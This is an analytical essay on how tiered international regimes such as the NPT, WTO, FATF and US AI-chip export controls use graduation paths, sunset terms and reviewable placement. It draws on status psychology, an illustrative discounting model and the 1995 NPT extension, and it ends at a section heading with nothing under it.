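# Graduation paths, sunset terms and reviewable placement in tiered international regimes

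## What are graduation paths, sunset terms and reviewable placement?

Many international regimes sort states into classes and give each class different rights or duties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars every other member from acquiring such weapons. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives developing countries later deadlines. Graduation paths, sunset terms and reviewable placement can keep a state's class from becoming permanent. A graduation path lets a state leave its class by meeting conditions, a sunset term ends the arrangement on a set date, and reviewable placement requires someone to reassess whether the state is in the right class.

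A government that has just been placed in a lower class will want to know how to get out of it. In November 2026 the United States began to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, which it considered unusually likely to let chips reach unauthorised users. Tham (2026) reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Singapore had offered to facilitate American checks on companies there, and that the two governments had agreed to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access". A government in Singapore's position has reason to ask what evidence would lift the requirement and whether anyone has to examine that evidence once it is submitted. If the requirement had an end date, the government could also wait for it to expire.

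### The three devices

A tier is a group of states to which a regime gives the same rights or duties, and these differ from one tier to another. Placement is the decision to put a particular state in a particular tier. A government can dispute either the tiers or its placement. For example, it may accept that some countries should need licences but deny that it should be one of them. Promotion moves a state to a tier with more access or rights, and demotion moves it to one with less access or fewer rights.

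A graduation path is a stated route by which a country moves from one tier to another by meeting criteria. Much of what happens in practice does not qualify, because the route is never stated. After 2023 the United Arab Emirates needed American licences for advanced chips, and Washington granted some of them only after months of negotiation. By the end, the Emirati technology company G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and taken Microsoft as a partner, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). This was successful conditionality, in which one side offers a benefit on condition that the other first changes its laws or conduct. It was not a graduation path, because other countries could see what had satisfied Washington but had no published criteria to meet and no assurance that the same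 steps would be enough again.

A sunset term is a date on which a measure or tier ends unless someone renews it. The state concerned does not have to do anything for this to happen. The date can apply to a whole tier, in which case every member leaves together, or to a single measure against a single country. Anti-dumping duties, which importing countries charge on foreign goods sold below their normal value, are an example of the second kind. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, each duty lapses after five years unless a review finds that the dumping and the injury would probably continue or recur.

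In American practice, an agency puts an "interim final rule" into force before it has dealt with public comments. The label sets no date on which the rule stops, so it does not amount to a sunset term. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the data-centre company Digital Realty, as saying that the American chip rule was "still an interim rule". Nah was right that details might change, but the word "interim" did not mean that the rule would expire.

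Reviewable placement is placement that a regime must re-examine at set intervals or on request, against stated criteria. The obligation is the defining feature, because any government can reconsider a decision when it likes. A chance to comment is weaker than an obligation to review. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on the chip rule. Singapore's companies can use that window to argue about the rule, but the window alone does not commit the American authorities to look at Singapore again in 2028. A review also differs from a sunset term because it can leave the state where it was, or lower if the regime allows demotion.

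A regime can have any of these devices without the others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies, has only a graduation path. It tells candidates what they must do to join, but it sets no date on which they become members and does not periodically re-examine who deserves to be in. The UN Security Council has at times limited sanctions to twelve months, which gives the target an end date even if it has no list of steps to follow. Review without a path is less familiar but possible. Suppose a regime checks every year how many controlled chips leak through each country, and a country's leakage depends mostly on smuggling routes that run through its neighbours. The country is reviewed every year against a published criterion, but it has no path it can follow by its own efforts.

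Some regimes, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have none of the three. The treaty's parties hold a review conference every five years to examine how it is operating, but they do not reconsider which states count as nuclear-weapon states, so placement is not reviewable.

### Restricted and concessional tiers

Whether a state wants to leave its tier depends on what the tier gives it. Members of a restricted tier get less access or fewer rights, so they gain by moving up. Members of a concessional tier carry lighter duties or get extra help, and they give up those benefits when they leave. People call both moves "graduation", which obscures the difference. A country graduates from the United Nations list of least developed countries because it has become richer or healthier, and it then starts to lose trade preferences and other support. Governments often try to delay this graduation.

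The restricted cases are the non-nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the candidates for OECD and European Union membership, the countries on the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering), and the less favoured destinations under US export controls, including those on AI chips. The concessional cases are developing-country status at the WTO, the least developed countries, and the developing countries with later deadlines under the Montreal Protocol. Anti-dumping duties fit neither group well, because they restrict one country's exporters of one product and create no tier of states. They are included because their five-year limit makes them a useful test of whether a sunset term ends the measure it applies to.

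The two kinds overlap somewhat. Joining the European Union brings votes and market access but also the duty to apply the whole body of EU law. Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972 and 1994, so promotion is a gain only if the state sees it as one. Non-nuclear-weapon states give up nuclear weapons but can claim help with civilian nuclear technology, so their restriction includes a concession.

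Still, what a regime has to guard against depends on whether a state gains or loses by leaving its tier. A state in a restricted tier has reason to volunteer evidence, and perhaps to overstate its progress. Singapore offered checks the day after the United States announced its rule. On the same day, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised closer scrutiny of data centres and said that Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub for goods bound for China, as Ang reported. Both statements were easy to make and neither proves that less will leak, but they are what one would expect from governments that want to leave a tier. A country that would lose a later deadline or a trade preference by graduating has no comparable reason to invite inspectors, and it may do better by disputing the statistics.

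Results do not carry over directly between tiers that grant benefits and tiers that impose restrictions. If few WTO members give up developing-country status, that is weak evidence about whether Singapore would try to escape a licence requirement. It would be better evidence about a compute regime that gave poorer states subsidised access and later expected them to give it up.

### Default rules

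A default rule, which determines what happens if the deciding body does nothing or cannot agree, can matter more than the criteria.

When a regime decides by unanimity, a single objector can end a measure that needs renewal but preserve one that needs repeal. For example, a regime with ten members might have a measure that restricts an outside state. If the measure expires on 31 December unless the members renew it, and nine want to renew it but one objects, the measure ends. If the measure has no end date, and nine want to repeal it but one objects, it stays.

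The effect is largest under unanimity. If a decision needs *k* votes out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it. In a body of ten, that is one member under unanimity, four if seven votes are needed, and five under a simple majority. In a body of eleven that decides by simple majority, blocking takes six members, which is itself a majority, so the default protects no minority if everyone votes. It then matters only when nobody calls a vote, which happens often enough because agendas are full and lifting a restriction on another country is rarely urgent.

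A sunset term benefits members of a restricted tier, who should want the restriction to lapse unless it is renewed, but it works against members of a concessional tier, who should want the concession to continue unless it is repealed. The risks also differ, since a sunset term may end a restriction while the danger remains, or end help before the recipient can do without it.

### Compute, and why states might be in tiers for it

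Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Governments that want to control access to compute usually cite security first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November chip rule, argues that large amounts of compute can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as designing more effective weapons of mass destruction or coordinating cyber-espionage.

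Chip controls are set by country, even though companies buy the chips, partly because of diversion, in which controlled goods reach a destination or user that was not authorised to have them. Sales records may not show where chips end up. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics that Tham cites. Most of that gap is ordinary commerce, in which a Singapore office pays for chips that go straight to a third country, but it makes the chips' final destination harder to trace. A customer in one country can also rent computing power from a data centre in another. Both problems depend partly on what the host government inspects and tolerates, which gives a supplier a reason to judge states as well as firms.

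The other part of the answer is administrative. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American officials want to sell AI technology widely, which earns money and draws countries away from Chinese suppliers, but they also want to keep the most capable systems under the physical control of the United States and close allies. Balancing these aims one deal at a time, as with G42, was slow. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to do so for all countries at once by sorting them into three tiers. Eighteen allies would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, most other countries would have been capped at roughly 50,000 each through 2027, and adversaries would have remained cut off.

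Critics of sorting states this way say it is crude and gives offence. The rule put India and almost two dozen NATO members in the middle tier, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that what looked like responsible security in Washington might look like coercion elsewhere. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, and industry critics argued that capped countries would turn to China for chips. American officials answered that China had few advanced chips to spare, but that answer applied to early 2025 and gets weaker as Chinese production grows. As it weakens, it matters more whether middle-tier states are willing to accept their placement.

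### The regimes compared

| Regime | Kind of tier | Who places a state | Main criteria | Who can move it | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Restricted | The treaty text | Whether the state had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | Nobody, short of amending the treaty | Placement stands |
| WTO developing-country status | Concessional | The state itself | No agreed criteria | The state itself | Status continues |
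| UN least developed countries | Concessional | UN General Assembly, on expert advice | Income, human assets, vulnerability | UN General Assembly | State stays on the list |
| Montreal Protocol | Concessional | The parties, using a treaty formula | Developing country with low use per person of listed chemicals | The parties | Later deadlines arrive on schedule |
| OECD | Restricted (candidates) | Member states | Reviews of law and policy | Member states, unanimously | Candidate stays outside |
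| European Union | Restricted (candidates) | Member states | Democracy, market economy, capacity to apply EU law | Member states, unanimously, with the European Parliament's consent | Candidate stays outside |
| FATF grey list | Restricted | FATF plenary, by consensus | Serious gaps in controls on illicit finance | FATF plenary, by consensus | Country stays listed |
| US export-control country groups | Restricted (less favoured groups) | US Commerce Department | Proliferation and security concerns, arms embargoes, membership of control regimes | US Commerce Department | Country stays in its group |
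| US AI diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Restricted (middle and bottom tiers) | US Commerce Department | Alliance and security ties | US Commerce Department | Placement stands |
| US AI chip rule, November 2026 | Restricted | US Commerce Department | Risk of diversion | US Commerce Department | Licence requirement stands |
| Anti-dumping duties | Restriction on exporters, not a tier | Importing country's authorities | Dumping that injures domestic industry | Importing country's authorities | Duty lapses after five years |

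In nine of the eleven rows, the state stays where it is if nobody acts. This benefits a WTO member that wants to keep its concessions but hurts a country on the grey list. Only the Montreal Protocol and the anti-dumping rules put a time limit on the existing arrangement.

The American rows involve no vote among states, so a single foreign government cannot block a change, but inertia can still delay one. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that for those eighteen months it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. A delay that long gives a country hoping to be removed from a list good reason to want a deadline for the decision.

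## Does a chance of promotion make a lower tier easier to accept?

A state is probably more willing to live in a lower tier if it expects to leave, but the effect wears off when promotion does not come. The experimental evidence is about people, not states. "Easier to accept" also covers three outcomes: acceptance, compliance and justification. A government accepts its tier when it stops contesting its placement or the tiers themselves. It complies when it does what the tier requires. The arrangement is justified if there are good reasons for it, whatever the government thinks. A government that needs chips may comply with a licence rule while denouncing it, and another may welcome the rule in public and then carry out no inspections. In both cases, the rule could still be unjustified.

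### Waiting for one's turn

Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, tried to explain why poor people in fast-growing countries often tolerate widening inequality. Albert Hirschman, who wrote the main text, compared them to drivers stuck in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts to move, a driver in the left lane cheers up, thinking the jam must be clearing. If only the right lane keeps moving, the driver suspects foul play and may eventually cross the double line. Hirschman called the initial good mood the "tunnel effect". The driver is pleased only because other people's progress is a sign that the left lane will move soon, not out of generosity.

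Hirschman's evidence was mostly surveys and the impressions of careful observers. In a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half of the respondents said their situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Most still said that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, citing jobs that friends or other Brazilians had found. These answers fit the tunnel effect, but they do not show that the respondents would have been angrier without those examples.

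Michael Rothschild's mathematical appendix shows how tolerance can run out without any new provocation. One group's income grows at a rate *g* while the other group's income stays flat. If the second group feels neither envy nor pleasure at the first group's success, its contentment after *t* years exceeds its starting level by

γη*gt* · e^(−*ht*)

Here γ is the weight the group puts on its future income, η is how strongly it initially expects to share in the growth, and *h* is how fast that hope fades. The expression rises, peaks at *t* = 1/*h*, then falls back towards zero. With *h* = 0.2, hope fades by about 18% a year and contentment peaks after five years. If the group also feels any envy, contentment ends up below where it began. Hirschman described tolerance as "like a credit that falls due at a certain date", and warned that rulers may get no notice of the date. So a regime whose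 lower tier is quiet in the third year has little reason to expect it to be quiet in the tenth.

Frequent promotions do not guarantee contentment either. A survey of American soldiers in 1944 found more frustration about promotion in the Air Corps, where promotions were common, than in the Military Police, where they were rare. The usual explanation is that other people's promotions had raised expectations. Hirschman guessed that the Air Corps had been more contented than the Military Police earlier in the war, before many of its members had risen as far as they could.

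The tunnel effect also depends on whom the people left behind see advancing, and why they think it is happening. They have to be able to imagine themselves in the same position. If a regime promotes only military allies, its promotions give a non-aligned state no reason for hope. People who attribute others' success to luck can hope to be lucky next, but those who attribute it to favouritism resent it from the start. Hirschman thought centralised decisions were especially likely to look like favouritism, which is a problem for American chip controls because one department of one government decides every placement. Published criteria might persuade governments that promotion depends on merit, but Hirschman thought the effect of that belief was hard to predict, since those left behind might defer to the winners, envy them or work harder to catch up.

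He also described people who believe that the total amount available is fixed, and therefore see a neighbour's gain as a sign that they will lose. Governments could react this way if chips were scarce and each newly promoted state received them first.

Later work has considered only incomes within countries, so applying Hirschman's idea to governments is an extrapolation. Durongkaveroj (2018) reviews the literature, and Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and Its Relevance for China* (2018) describes the Chinese public as generally satisfied with rising inequality but suggests this is unlikely to last indefinitely.

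### Open, token and closed groups

Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam tested something closer to a tier system in *Responding to Membership in a Disadvantaged Group* (1990). They placed undergraduates in a low-status group and gave them a test that could get them into a high-status group, whose members would enter a lottery for a much larger cash prize. They then told all the undergraduates that they had failed.

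The experimenters led some participants to believe that the upper group was open to anyone who passed, some that a 30% quota applied to people from their group, some that the quota was 2%, and some that the upper group was closed to them. They also varied how close each participant had supposedly come to the pass mark. Participants could then accept the result, ask for a retest through the permitted procedure, or protest individually outside that procedure. They could also try to get the whole lower group to act, within the rules or outside them.

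When the upper group was open, participants tended to accept the result or ask for a retest. Under the quotas, even one of 2%, they preferred to protest individually and outside the rules. Only those facing a completely closed group favoured collective protest outside the rules. Participants who had narrowly failed were more inclined to act for themselves, and those who had failed badly were more inclined to accept their position.

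A token chance therefore kept people from organising without making them content. The result for near misses weakens the case that a graduation path will calm a lower tier, because the states that come closest to qualifying may be the most aggrieved. Those states are also likely to be the ones whose cooperation matters most.

Singapore and Thailand answered the November 2026 chip rule with separate assurances to Washington, which fits the experiment. However, they had other reasons to act alone, including competition for the same data centres. The students were also strangers to each other, with a small prize at stake and no history as a group. States have embassies, alliances and decades in which to organise, so a token path to promotion might be less effective at keeping them from acting together. A survey experiment could come closer to the situation of states by describing a treaty to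 officials or voters in excluded countries, varying whether its upper tier is open, nearly closed or closed, and asking how their government should respond to a rejection.

### Do states react as people do?

Most researchers who apply these ideas to states start from social identity theory, the psychological theory that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Larson and Shevchenko (2010) used it in *Status Seekers* to explain Chinese and Russian foreign policy after the Cold War. In their later book, *Quest for Status*, they distinguish emulation (copying the leading powers), competition with those powers, and creativity (seeking recognition for something else). On the usual reading of the theory, a state will emulate a high-status club that looks open to it and is more likely to compete if the club looks closed.

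*Prestige Matters*, an International Security policy brief, describes how the Clinton administration in the 1990s made entry to the World Trade Organization, NATO and the G7 conditional on progress towards liberal democracy and free markets. China and Russia carried out domestic reforms but stayed outside these institutions, and for a time competed with the United States for prestige. Russia then cooperated extensively after the attacks of September 2001, sharing intelligence and accepting American bases in Central Asia. The United States still did not "graduate" Russia from the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a Cold War law that denied normal trade relations to states that restricted emigration, and this became a major irritant in Russian political circles.

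This history supports the view that unrewarded reform causes frustration. It is less clear that exclusion produces rivalry, since by Larson and Shevchenko's own account both countries became more cooperative around 2001, when they were still outside most of these clubs. They also conclude that joining Western clubs built on shared values is impractical for powers that want to keep a distinct identity. If promotion requires such powers to become more like the states at the top, the chance of it may have little appeal.

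The political scientist Rohan Mukherjee says in LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023) that rising powers care about an institution's procedural fairness as well as its openness. By procedural fairness he means whether the institution treats them the same way as the great powers. He studied the United States and the maritime laws of war in the nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and nuclear non-proliferation in the early Cold War. In each case he followed one state in one institution over time, so he could hold much else constant while the institution's rules changed. But these are only three cases, all of rising powers, and most states in a middle tier for compute would be smaller. Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues argue in *Moral authority and status in International Relations* that when small and middle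 powers seek status, even by competing for it, they can end up supporting the existing system.

A more basic objection is that a state is not a person. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status*, a summary of Mukherjee's book, asks readers to imagine a successful professional who wants to join a powerful club and then to extrapolate to a country. Hymans (2002) warned that applying social identity theory to international politics raised serious problems of external validity, meaning that laboratory results might not hold there. In the original theory, a group is permeable if an individual can leave a lower group and join a higher one. When a regime promotes Singapore, no individual moves from one group to another, so the promotion is closer to a whole group rising in rank.

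Ward (2017), in *Lost in Translation*, argues that the standard account misreads the theory, which, read properly, reveals little about how persistent denial of status affects international politics. In Ward's view, status-seeking turns into geopolitical competition if states treat militarily or economically important resources as marks of status and their leaders believe they can change who has status. Ward tests the standard account on Germany before 1914 and Imperial Japan, two cases that ought to suit it, and finds serious problems in both. Mukherjee, by contrast, cites Japan in the early 1920s as a rising power that accepted a disadvantageous order. Japan can be cited in support of both theories, so a few great-power histories will not settle which is right.

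Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, proposes studying how individuals react to worry about their country's standing, because individuals differ in interests and psychology. This seems the safer way to use the laboratory findings. For example, a trade ministry may welcome a graduation path that saves the country's data-centre industry, while nationalist politicians treat the entry test as an insult. The government's position will then depend on which group prevails.

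### End dates as insurance

A sunset term can make a poor position acceptable to a state without anyone having to judge it worthy of a better one. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos treats limited duration as insurance. A state that cannot foresee how an agreement will work out may refuse to join permanently but agree to join for a few years. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos shows formally that states use finite terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome.

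Coffee is a good example because the parties knew they were unequal. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes how the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporter a quota, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers were growing fast and did not want to be tied to small shares. They could agree because the quotas would expire and they would bargain again. They changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by the 1983 agreement Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

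Koremenos also analysed 234 randomly selected agreements and found strong support for the prediction that uncertainty goes with finite duration. This is evidence about which terms negotiators choose and does not measure whether the weaker parties resented their position less, although the coffee case suggests that some would not have signed otherwise. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) adds support for the idea that states learn from experience, arguing that governments reopen investment treaties after they discover what their commitments mean in practice.

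An end date protects the stronger side too. Koremenos thinks it quite likely that the United States would not have joined a coffee agreement with no end date. A supplier of chips might grant more access if it could reconsider in three years. The two sides may still want terms of different lengths. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* points out that a state that expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that are costly to leave. The coffee case also differs from unilateral export controls, because coffee exporters could refuse to sign, while a country under such controls cannot veto them and can only look for chips elsewhere.

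### When is joining worth it?

Even a small chance of promotion can matter, as this invented example shows. Suppose a state gets benefits worth 40 a year in the lower tier, 100 in the upper tier and 55 outside the regime. It values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's. Each year in the lower tier, it has a probability *q* of permanent promotion.

A state in the upper tier gets 100 a year for good, which is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Staying outside is worth 55/0.1 = 550. A state in the lower tier gets 40 now, and next year it has either moved up or is still waiting, so the value *V* of the lower tier is

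*V* = 40 + 0.9[1,000*q* + (1 − *q*)*V*]

which gives

*V* = (40 + 900*q*)/(0.1 + 0.9*q*)

With no chance of promotion, *V* is 400 and the state stays out. The state joins once *V* exceeds 550, which happens when *q* is above 15/405, or about 3.7%. At that rate, the average wait for promotion is 27 years.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of promotion needed | Average wait at that chance |
|---|---|---|
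| Basic case | 3.7% | 27 years |
| Compliance costs 10 a year in the lower tier | 6.2% | 16 years |
| Compliance costs 10 a year in both tiers | 7.9% | 13 years |
| No compliance cost, but staying outside is worth 70 a year | 11.1% | 9 years |

The last row applies to chips. If Chinese suppliers improve what a state can get outside an American regime, the promotion path looks worse even though its criteria haven't changed.

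The same model can include a sunset term. If the lower tier ends after *N* years and all its members then get upper-tier access, joining is worth 400 + 600 × 0.9^*N*, which exceeds 550 only if *N* is 13 or less. A state would accept an uncertain path with an average wait of 27 years but refuse a guaranteed wait of 14, because the uncertain path includes some chance of promotion in the first few years, and early gains count for much more than late ones. Few governments reason this way, and a government that has to defend the arrangement at home might well prefer a fixed date.

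The model assumes the state believes the promise. Suppose the regime announces a 10% yearly chance of promotion, which would make the lower tier worth about 684, but the government suspects promotion will never happen. If the government cannot leave later, it should join only if it thinks the promise is at least 53% likely to be genuine. Doubt is reasonable when elections can change who has to keep the promise. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, analyses this problem for international agreements generally. The European Union has also kept candidates waiting after they met its stated conditions.

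The calculation also leaves out resentment. If being in the lower tier feels as bad as losing 10 a year, resentment raises the required chance of promotion to 6.2%, just as the compliance cost does. But resentment need not stay constant. India's objection to the 1967 nuclear cutoff has lasted for decades, and the tunnel effect implies that resentment will grow over time if a path stops leading to promotion.

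The single figure *q* also doesn't show whether the criteria are fair. A regime could promote 5% of its lower tier every year but always choose allies, leaving every other state with no chance. Even a state with a good chance may object to how it is judged. Osborne, Huo and Smith (2014) summarise research on organisations which found that people were more willing to accept an institution's policies when they felt fairly treated and therefore respected. That finding is also about individuals, but it agrees with Mukherjee's emphasis on procedure.

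### Does promotion only buy quiet?

Critics can use the laboratory result to argue against graduation paths, because a 2% quota discouraged collective protest even though it was clearly unfair. The upper tier of an international regime could discourage opposition in the same way by admitting two or three of the strongest excluded states, which might otherwise have led it, and leaving the rest to lobby one by one. The upper tier also writes the entry test, so it can set conditions that serve its commercial interests as well as its security. Removing Huawei equipment from the Emirati company G42 had an obvious connection to security. G42's partnership with Microsoft may have given Washington a better view of what the company was doing, but it was also good business for an American firm.

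Passing the test for promotion does not show that a state accepts the hierarchy. The article *Socialisation* argues that China and Russia thoroughly internalised certain Western norms and that this enabled them to challenge the existing order of status and power. A regime that measured only compliance would have counted their adoption of those norms as a success.

Closing the upper tier would not make it fairer. States that could have qualified would lose real access, and the others would gain only a stronger motive to protest, which helps them if the protest succeeds. A path with published criteria also lets a rejected state challenge the decision by showing that it met the criteria or that a promoted state did not.

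This reply works well for some graduation paths and poorly for others. A reviewer can check how many of the states that met the criteria moved up within, say, two years, whether upper-tier members could pass the test themselves, and whether each criterion relates to the danger that the tiers are meant to reduce. If the answers are bad, a lack of complaint from lower-tier states does not justify their placement. Good answers would justify how the regime places states, but the regime would still have to show that the danger justifies having tiers at all.

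Members of the top tier may have their own reasons to limit promotions. Mukherjee told LSE Review of Books that status is scarce because a club loses prestige as it grows. Access to compute is partly different. Unless chips were in short supply, Japan's access would remain just as useful if Singapore regained licence-free access. The upper tier of a compute regime therefore has less to lose from promotions than a club whose main benefit is prestige.

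## What happens when the top tier is closed for good, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives states in its lower tier no way to move up, yet nearly every state that joined is still a member. This is hard to reconcile with the view that states tolerate a restricted tier only if they can graduate from it.

### The 1967 cutoff and the bargain around it

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. India does not qualify because it first tested a device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff.

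Moving the date would take an amendment approved by a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Any one of the five can therefore keep the tier closed.

A state's conduct cannot move it into or out of the top tier. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. If Britain scrapped its last warhead, it would still meet the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

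A closed top tier makes sense for the treaty because its purpose is to stop more states from getting the bomb, and a rule that promoted any state that tested one would reward proliferation. Compute is different because giving a well-supervised state more chips is not in itself the harm that the controls are meant to prevent.

Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, while the treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. In return, Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to sharing it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The inequality can end only if the top tier gives up its weapons, and Article VI sets no deadline for that.

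Governments saw the problem at the time. Argentine critics called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to *The NPT at 50* in Arms Control Today. A list published by the IAEA shows that four states voted against the text in the UN General Assembly in 1968 and 21 abstained. The abstainers included Argentina, Brazil, India and France, although the treaty would put France in the top tier.

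### A time limit that suited the allies first

The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Onderco explains in *Networked Nonproliferation* that the pressure for one came mainly from America's European allies. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind, and Italy's delegate warned against putting future generations in "an iron corset". Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with an easy exit for any state. The Soviet Union refused the easy exit, and the final joint draft set the term at 25 years, roughly the age of the nuclear era at the time. The fixed term was insurance in Koremenos's sense, since nobody could foresee how the technology would develop.

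Article X(2), which limits the treaty's duration, was weaker than a sunset term. It required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The conference could not end the treaty immediately or move a state from one tier to the other, and the article has no default rule if no option wins a majority. If the treaty had eventually expired, the five nuclear-weapon states' promise to negotiate disarmament would have ended along with the restriction on the other parties.

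By 1995 the Europeans no longer wanted the limit. The United States had offered them military assistance and nuclear protection, and several of them, especially Germany, had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted faster disarmament, so it now had more use for the limit.

### The choice in 1995

Two weeks before the 1995 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, South African officials showed their deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, a chart of five options. Jean du Preez (2026) describes the chart from inside the delegation in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*.

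| Option | What happens when a period ends |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | No period ends, so there is no further decision |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods, automatic | The treaty continues unless a review conference decides otherwise |
| Successive periods, by vote | The treaty continues only if the parties vote for another period |
| Successive periods, conditional | Each review conference sets and checks conditions, such as progress on disarmament |

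Russia and the Western nuclear powers campaigned for indefinite extension. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Canada's draft for that option had 111 sponsors. Mexico also proposed indefinite extension but attached further measures. Indonesia and 13 other states wanted rolling periods of 25 years. Some people, including an adviser to South Africa's foreign minister, supported a single fixed period, but nobody submitted a draft for it.

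The treaty had 178 parties, so a majority was 90 and Canada's list looked decisive. Rauf, who collected the signatures for Canada, describes them as commitments in *Paradise Lost* (2020). Du Preez doubts that all the signatories would have kept them. Many non-aligned delegates told the South Africans privately that they had signed without instructions from their capitals. Two advocacy groups that studied delegations' statements counted only 63 to 73 in favour of unconditional indefinite extension. Malaysia's delegate said that a secret ballot would have changed the outcome. Nobody can check, because the conference never voted or settled whether a ballot would be secret.

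South Africa proposed the compromise. Mbeki thought the treaty too important to risk on a limited extension, but wanted a permanent extension to come with a set of principles. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, turned this into a package, as he recounts in UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005). The conference adopted the package without a vote on 11 May 1995.

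Only the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely was legally binding. Two other decisions were politically binding, so a state could break them without breaking the treaty. The first strengthened the review process by adding preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a five-yearly conference and asking reviewers to look forward as well as back. The second set out principles and objectives, including a test-ban treaty by 1996, early talks on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* gives the full text.

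The package also needed support from the Arab states, which objected to permanent duties while Israel remained outside the treaty. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a separate resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and to work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt and Syria still put on record that they could not support indefinite extension.

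### What the non-nuclear states gave up

The non-nuclear states gave up a scheduled vote at which the five nuclear powers needed their support. Concessions in the months before the 1995 conference suggest that the vote had given them some leverage. The United States decided to end its nuclear tests and dropped its demand for a ten-year exit clause in the test-ban talks. Britain and France stopped asking for a right to test in exceptional circumstances. On the eve of the conference, the five also agreed on a Security Council resolution on security assurances for non-nuclear states. Dhanapala treats the American change on testing as crucial to the outcome. The end of the Cold War had made all of these steps easier, so the deadline only partly explains them.

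After the decision, the five nuclear-weapon states had less to lose. China tested a bomb four days later, on 15 May, and France began a new series of tests in September, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995). Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, as the package had promised. It is still not in force, and *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) lists China, Russia and the United States among the nine states that must still ratify it.

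Nigeria's delegate predicted in 1995 that permanence would remove the urge to negotiate disarmament quickly. Malaysia's argued that rolling periods would amount to indefinite extension while keeping a legal basis for judging the five nuclear-weapon states. But the threat behind this argument, to let the treaty lapse, was hard for non-nuclear states to carry out because it would have freed their neighbours to arm. For South Africa, that danger outweighed the leverage.

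The choice between automatic renewal and renewal by vote also mattered a lot. Under automatic renewal, the disappointed states would have needed a majority of all the parties to stop the treaty, so the five could have ignored most complaints. Renewal by vote would have given much more leverage to the lower tier, but also to anyone else who wanted to cause trouble. The treaty now has 191 parties, so renewal by the majority in Article X(2) would take 96 votes. If the vote had been held at the 2026 Review Conference, where about 130 states took part, 35 delegations could have ended the treaty by voting no or abstaining. Du Preez, whose ministry first leaned towards renewal by vote, thinks the parties might have been unable to agree on another period when renewal fell due in 2022.

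### Reviews without consequences for placement

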